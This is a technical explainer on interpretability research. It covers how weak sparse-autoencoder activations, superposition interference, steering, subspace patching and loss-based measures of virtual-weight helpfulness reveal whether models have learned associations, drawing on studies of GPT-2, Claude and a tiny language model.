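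The effect of changing a weak activation also depends on the layer. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, found that the plateaus become flatter with each successive layer. When the researchers held the outputs of the model's neuron layers fixed, the plateaus disappeared, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference. A weak activation near the end of a model has fewer neuron layers after it that could filter it out.

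All these experiments change many features together, so they can't replace a test on the feature in question. Sparse autoencoders make such a test possible, but the results can depend on the autoencoder. According to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), pushing activations along an autoencoder feature's direction can affect the output more or less than pushing them along a baseline direction, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it activates at a time. Features from autoencoders with fewer active features had larger effects.

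*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from autoencoder features lack the plateaus found around real ones. A researcher who varies a feature inside an assembled activation might therefore miss a threshold that the model normally applies. Varying the feature within a real activation, as in the equation above, is safer.

### Why strong steering says little about weak activations

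Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the direction can control the model's output, but not that the model responds to the feature's weak activations on unrelated text. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.5)$, where *a* is the feature's activation, outputs 9.5 when *a* is 10 and zero when *a* is 0.1.

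Strong steering also magnifies interference. Suppose another feature has an overlap of 0.05 with the bridge feature. When the bridge feature is at its normal maximum of 1, the other feature receives 0.05, which a threshold could easily remove. Steering the bridge feature to 10 raises this to 0.5. Some of the change in the output may then come from features that the bridge feature would never noticeably affect in ordinary use.

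### Interference can change the output

A large effect on the output doesn't prove that a weak activation is a learned association. The clearest counterexamples are adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that these inputs may work by adding up many small amounts of interference. If 100 features are each active at 0.1 and each has an overlap of 0.05 with a target feature, together they raise its reading by 0.5. If the signs of the overlaps were random, the typical total would be only 0.05, and a small negative bias could usually remove it.

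In the original toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Training the models to resist attacks reduced superposition.

Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because they could not control its superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a simpler one raised it only to 128. Interference could have caused the larger increase by pushing features above their thresholds. The increase could also come from the autoencoder, if attacked images produce activations unlike those it was trained on.

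A better test removes the overlap itself. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers with fewer dimensions than classes. Successful attacks closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the classifier had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An earlier version of this paper is the source of the Llama 3 8B figures used for the chance baseline.

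Stevinson and colleagues also kept one class perpendicular to the others, which still overlapped with each other. Attacks between the overlapping classes then did not change the perpendicular class's inputs. This is strong evidence that interference caused the errors in these models, because changing the overlaps changed the attacks. They say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this vulnerability, and that attacks on other models may exploit different weaknesses.

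Even here, interference and association are not fully separate. In larger image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlaps after training with different random seeds, and related classes such as cats and dogs were closer together. An attack can therefore exploit interference whose pattern comes from the training data. Attacks also combine features in ways that natural data never does, so they show that interference can control an output, but they don't show that it often does so on ordinary inputs.

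The CLIP experiment comes somewhat closer to ordinary inputs, because the images contained recognisable objects. Gandelsman and colleagues found neurons with several apparently unrelated meanings and exploited them by generating images that showed one object alongside things linked to a different class through shared neurons. For the dog and deer pair, an average of 22.7 images out of 100 misled CLIP, compared with 0.3 with random neurons. For four other pairs, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0.

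These are the same kind of neurons, and each has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. An ablation averaged over ordinary photographs could easily miss an effect that appears when several of them respond together. However, a neuron's meanings may be more related than they seem. One neuron is linked to both "yacht" and "cabriolet", which are luxury vehicles, and another to "snowy", "closings" and "advent", which all suit winter. Some of CLIP's mistakes may come from such associations rather than from interference.

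### The dispute over subspace patching

An intervention can also create an effect that does not occur naturally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued this about subspace patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* In subspace patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, takes the part of the activation that lies along one direction in the first run, and inserts it into the second. If the output changes accordingly, the direction seems to carry the information that the model uses.

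Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but the next layer ignores it. The second is always zero on natural inputs, but the next layer would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Now patch along the diagonal between them, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input with the concept to one without it:

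$$(-1, 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (0, 1)$$

Patching the dormant coordinate to 1 changes the output by switching on a pathway that natural inputs leave off. The change therefore doesn't show that the model uses the concept on natural inputs, although it appears to.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most researchers would consider sound. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The disagreement is about how often real experiments go wrong in this way and whether the proposed test identifies the ones that do, not about the arithmetic of the example.

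Ablating a weak activation could give a misleading result even though it changes the model very little. If a feature's estimated direction includes a dormant part, subtracting a small activation moves the dormant coordinate only slightly, but the genuine effect is also small. When both effects are proportional to the activation, the false effect makes up the same share of the total however weak the activation is. A researcher can check for this by splitting the direction into the part that varies on natural inputs and the dormant part, which does not, and ablating each separately. If only ablating the dormant part changes the output, the intervention has not shown that the model uses the weak activation.

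## Measuring which connections between features help the model

Ablating a weak activation shows whether it matters on the inputs tested. The connection that produced the activation is a weight, which is the same on every input, so researchers can also measure its average effect on the model's loss over a large body of text. If the connection lowers the loss, the weak activations it produces probably express a learned association. If it raises the loss or makes no difference, they are more likely to be interference from superposition.

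### Weight superposition

A feature in one layer affects a later feature by adding its direction to the activations, which the later feature reads with its own weights. The strength of this direct effect is the virtual weight

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

where $d_s$ is the direction of the source feature and $e_t$ holds the weights that read the target feature. On any given input, the source contributes its activation times $V_{st}$.

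When features outnumber dimensions, training can't set all these weights independently. The toy model in Olah and colleagues' two-seed comparison has 100 features and 20 dimensions, so only 2,000 numbers determine its 10,000 virtual weights. If every direction has length 1, the lower bound on overlap given earlier means that the 9,900 weights between different features, which should all be zero, have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

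Because of weight superposition, even a researcher with a perfect list of features would find connections between them that serve no purpose. These are called interference weights. The connection from the "island" feature to the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the earlier example may be one.

### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues propose two ways to say which weights are interference. The first splits each observed weight *U* into two parts:

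$$U_{ij} = U^{\text{ideal}}_{ij} + U^{\text{interference}}_{ij}$$

The ideal weight is roughly what training would produce if it could adjust the virtual weights directly, with no narrow space in between. The second definition asks how much the loss rises when a researcher sets the weight to zero:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(\text{unchanged})$$

A weight is real if this is clearly positive and interference if it is near zero or negative.

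The two definitions can give different answers in the cases that matter here. If the Wikipedia autoencoder had room for every word, it would connect "Christmas" only to itself, so under the first definition the weight from "December" to "Christmas" is entirely interference. Under the second, the weight is probably real, because "December" usually brings the "Christmas" reading closer to the right value, so removing the weight should raise the loss. The second definition better matches the question of whether the model has learned an association.

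The first also has a technical problem. Suppose a circuit has to double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding the two features' ideal weights would give 4. Olah and colleagues had assumed that ideal weights add up, but now suspect that they sometimes combine more like a maximum. Methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms often assume addition too. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on a model in which the interference is known.

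### Cheaper substitutes for the loss

In the simple toy model, real weights are large and interference weights small, so a size threshold almost works. It fails in the harder version, with 128 features and 16 dimensions, where the two kinds overlap in size. Olah and colleagues trained that model to imitate

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax - 0.1)$$

The matrix *A* has eight blocks of 16 features. About 10% of the entries within each block are non-zero, with values between 0 and 1, so roughly 205 of the matrix's 16,384 entries are real connections. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically overlap by 0.25, and about a quarter of the real connections are weaker than that.

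Ablating every weight takes too long in a large model, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues therefore compared four scores that take less computation with the loss-based definition, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target.

| Score | Calculation |
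|---|---|
| Virtual weight | $V_{st}$ |
| Expected attribution (ERA) | $V_{st}$ times the average of $a_s$, counting it as zero wherever the target is off |
| Target-weighted attribution (TWERA) | $V_{st}$ times the average of $a_s a_t$, divided by the average of $a_t$ |
| Frequency | How often the source and target are both active |

The scores looked much more promising when Olah and colleagues judged them by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured, rather than by how many real weights they found. Missing a hundred trivial weights does less harm than missing one important weight.

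*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced ERA and TWERA in work on larger models. TWERA adds a weighting by the target's activation because small activations are often polysemantic. This weighting makes TWERA a poor tool for explaining weak activations. Suppose source P is active at 1 on 90 tokens where the target barely fires, at 0.1, and source Q is active at 1 on 10 tokens where the target reaches 10. If both have the same virtual weight, ERA scores P nine times as high as Q, but TWERA scores Q about eleven times as high as P, even though P accounts for most of the weak activations.

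All the scores that rely on shared activity handle inhibition poorly. If one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero however much the model depends on it. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so TWERA does more than remove large interference weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA values depend on the text used to count shared activity, which makes them less reliable as a description of the weights themselves.

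*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes in an appendix that the loss-based standard has its own weakness, because removing one weight at a time ignores how weights act together. Suppose two features always appear together, and by accident one raises an unrelated output by 0.3 while the other lowers it by 0.3. Removing only the negative weight leaves the output 0.3 too high, so the test counts that weight as helpful, even though removing both weights would change nothing.

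Arora and colleagues rebuilt the 128-feature model and scored weights by how well the model worked when it kept only the best ones. Their method repeatedly keeps a random number of the top-scoring weights, suppresses the others, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Both this method and an existing gradient-based one did far better than the four scores that take little compute. The model had a lower loss with the right subset of weights than with all of them, which is good evidence that some of the weights were harmful in combination. However, they had to freeze the weights that compress the features to reproduce the original behaviour reliably, so training could adjust only how the model read the features out.

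### A language model small enough to measure

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss-based definition to a trained language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has one layer, 256 dimensions, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

They replaced the model's layer of neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input. They then wrote out every direct connection among tokens, positions, the 4,096 features and the scores for possible next tokens. Some connections run through attention, and others determine which earlier tokens attention draws on. The model has no normalisation, so each connection is a fixed product of matrices. Writing them all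 out turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights. With an error term for what the transcoder misses, the expanded model reproduces the original's output exactly.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

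Here *a* lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and *p* gives the model's probability for each token. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weight *w* that affects the score of a single token *j*, it becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where *s* is the activation of the source. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active.

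Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a researcher removes the weight, which is the second definition again. For a weight to a single token's score, it is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big]$$

where *t* is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that token is *j* and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the first term is the cost of taking probability away from other tokens, and the second is the credit for promoting the right one.

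Two invented weights show the difference. The last two columns give averages per occurrence of the source token, in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms.

| Continuation | Weight | Predicted probability | Actual frequency | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Never occurs | 1 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.00005 | −0.00006 |

The second weight is twice as large, but the first is 400 times as effective.

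The two measures are closely related. For small weights, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) \approx \text{effectiveness}(w) + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(\mathbf{1}_{j=t} - p_j)\big]$$

The last term compares how often a token follows the source with how often the model predicts it will. If training could set each virtual weight separately, it would bring this term to zero, and every effective weight would be helpful. Because the weights have to share 256 dimensions, training can't correct them all, and some remain harmful. The loss was also still falling when training ended, so longer training might have corrected some of the harmful weights.

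### From "IN" to "utions"

The clearest interference weight appears when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE by correctly predicting "E" after "IN". It predicts "E" because all three paths through the model give that token a fairly high score, while each path gives its highest score to a different token. The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the neurons.

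The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The credit term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, and a positive weight can only raise the loss. Neither tokens nor next-token scores come from a learned dictionary, so a badly separated feature can't explain this weight. The weight is therefore better evidence of interference than any stray response of a sparse autoencoder feature.

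The weight also does very little harm. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to keep it improbable. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" was no longer in the top group. "T" came first and "E" second, and the rest of the group were also upper-case continuations that could plausibly follow "IN".

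Some large weights do help the model. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to a Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. A feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. These links to another script resemble the Hebrew feature's weak responses to other scripts, but the weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved them down the list, although some other harmful weights stayed near the top.

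### The newline feature

One feature in the same model shows how these measurements relate to weak activations. It activates strongly only on newline tokens, especially in the repeated declarations common in languages such as Java, and much more weakly on some whitespace tokens. The obvious guess is that newline tokens have a large positive weight to the feature and whitespace tokens have a small one.

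Turner and colleagues found instead that whitespace tokens have the feature's strongest negative weights. Newline has a small positive weight, far below the largest ones, which come from positions in the text. Those position weights are misleading, because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. The remainder is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input needed for the feature to fire.

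The input that activates the feature comes through attention from earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Newline and whitespace receive similar amounts of it. The negative direct weights raise the amount that whitespace needs. Suppose the feature fires by however much its total input exceeds 1, and that newline adds 0.1 while whitespace subtracts 0.7:

| Input through attention | Activation on newline | Activation on whitespace |
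|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The weak activation of 0.3 is what remains of a strong one, as with the banana feature's response to a duck's bill. Whitespace has a strong negative link to the feature, but a researcher who looked only at the activation would probably infer a weak positive one.

These negative weights are among the most helpful that the feature receives, so they are probably learned and not accidental. Scores based on shared activity would undervalue them. In the first row, the feature is off when whitespace appears, so ERA gives the connection no credit for that case. Turner and colleagues instead calculate what the feature would have done without the weight:

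$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - s\,w)$$

Here *f* is the feature's activation and $f_{\text{pre}}$ is its total input before the threshold. Without the whitespace weight, the activation in the first row would be 0.5, so the change is −0.5.

Because the negative weight helps the model, we know that suppressing the feature on whitespace is useful, but we don't know whether the remaining activation of 0.3 is useful too. The feature predicts both newlines and other whitespace, so a weak activation in a code block could help the model, or it could be the result of incomplete suppression and make the model worse. To find out which, a researcher would have to remove the weak activation and measure the loss.

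### Half the weights help

Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights from about 537 million tokens. They then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen. The last column compares the increase in loss with 4.94 nats, which is how much lower the trained model's loss is than that of guessing every token with equal probability.

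| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the model's improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.003% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 0.2% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 1.4% |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. So most connections in this model barely matter, but you can't identify them by size. With 99% of the weights gone, the number left was about equal to the original model's parameter count, and the pruned model performed much worse.

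The effectiveness scores have no natural gap between real weights and interference. The scores for the weights from "IN" range over ten orders of magnitude without separating into two groups. In a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, the most effective were all helpful, and those in between were a mix of helpful and harmful. Effectiveness can therefore identify a model's most important connections and many that are irrelevant, but a researcher has to measure the loss to tell whether a moderately effective connection helps.

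That measurement takes a lot of compute, so Turner and colleagues measured only a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of these weights were helpful and 12.7% had no effect. The researchers take this as a sign that no way of choosing weights will produce a much sparser model as long as it is described in terms of these tokens and features.

The 47.6% figure is weaker evidence about associations than it looks. If a token never follows the source, the helpfulness formula counts every positive weight to it as harmful and every negative weight as helpful, whatever produced them. If crowding gave such weights random signs, half of them would count as helpful. About 55% of the sampled weights that had any effect were helpful, which is not far above half. Some of the helpful weights may only cancel other interference, like the negative weight in the example of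 two features that always appear together.

The helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss by about 13 times as much in total as the harmful ones raised it. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of all the weights, or about 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and that preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. Neither estimate accounts for interactions between weights. A reduction in loss that is large compared with those from other connections of the same kind is good evidence of an association, but a slight reduction is only weak evidence.

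Helpfulness is also an average over tokens. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, even when its average effect is clearly positive. A connection that expresses a real association can still produce a misleading weak activation on a particular passage.

The results also depend on which features are chosen. The transcoder contains several features that respond to unrelated things, and the attention heads may also combine several functions. If one feature stands for both islands and suspension bridges, its weight to the Golden Gate Bridge feature could help the model because of the suspension bridges, but a researcher might conclude that the model associates the Golden Gate Bridge with islands. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of units, such as languages or parts of speech, might describe the same model with far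 fewer connections.

### Attempts in larger models

Nobody appears to have measured how much individual connections help a large language model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 900 trillion ordered pairs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses no dictionary and charts possible connections between attention heads, neurons and other built-in parts from the weights alone. It still has to screen 630 million candidates in GPT-2 Small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B. Such a map shows which connections the weights make possible, so it would include ones like the connection from "IN" to "utions".

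Ameisen and colleagues report that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. These are plausible interference weights, but they could also be inhibitory. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues limited the analysis to 2,931 features active on two-digit additions, and most of the remaining connections made sense to a reader. Limiting the domain removes many irrelevant connections with little effort, but it could also hide the origin of a stray activation if the source lies outside the domain.

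*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) scores the connection between two parts of a model's weight matrices by multiplying how much both take part in processing the same data by how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. Interventions on the weights confirmed selected connections. The score is similar to ERA and TWERA, and as with those, a high value indicates that a connection has an effect but doesn't establish that the effect helps the model.

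Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predicted from the weights which next tokens a feature would promote, then tested the predictions in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They removed each feature on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the score of its main predicted token. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and the test, the change was larger than for a similar feature with no clear set of tokens. The experiment supports inferring a feature's function from the weights in models of realistic size, but it covers only the strongest activations and measures token scores rather than loss.

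Another approach is to prevent most connections from forming in the dictionary. Drori's forum post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025) describes transcoders trained with an on-off mask for each virtual weight and a penalty on the number of masks left on, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Drori calls the preliminary results moderately encouraging. But a simpler set of connections may not be the one the model uses. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori later found that small, readable circuits from a related method could misrepresent the model's computation.

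A researcher doesn't need to test every pair of features to explain a single weak activation. Olah and colleagues expected the loss-based test to be feasible for small numbers of weights in real models. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active on a token, so only a few hundred sources could have contributed directly to a weak activation of a bridge feature in that dictionary. Removing a connection changes nothing when its source is inactive, so the test needs only text on which the source is active. The amount of such text needed is still a problem, since even in the tiny model Turner and colleagues needed a great deal of data to tell whether a typical weight helped or hurt.
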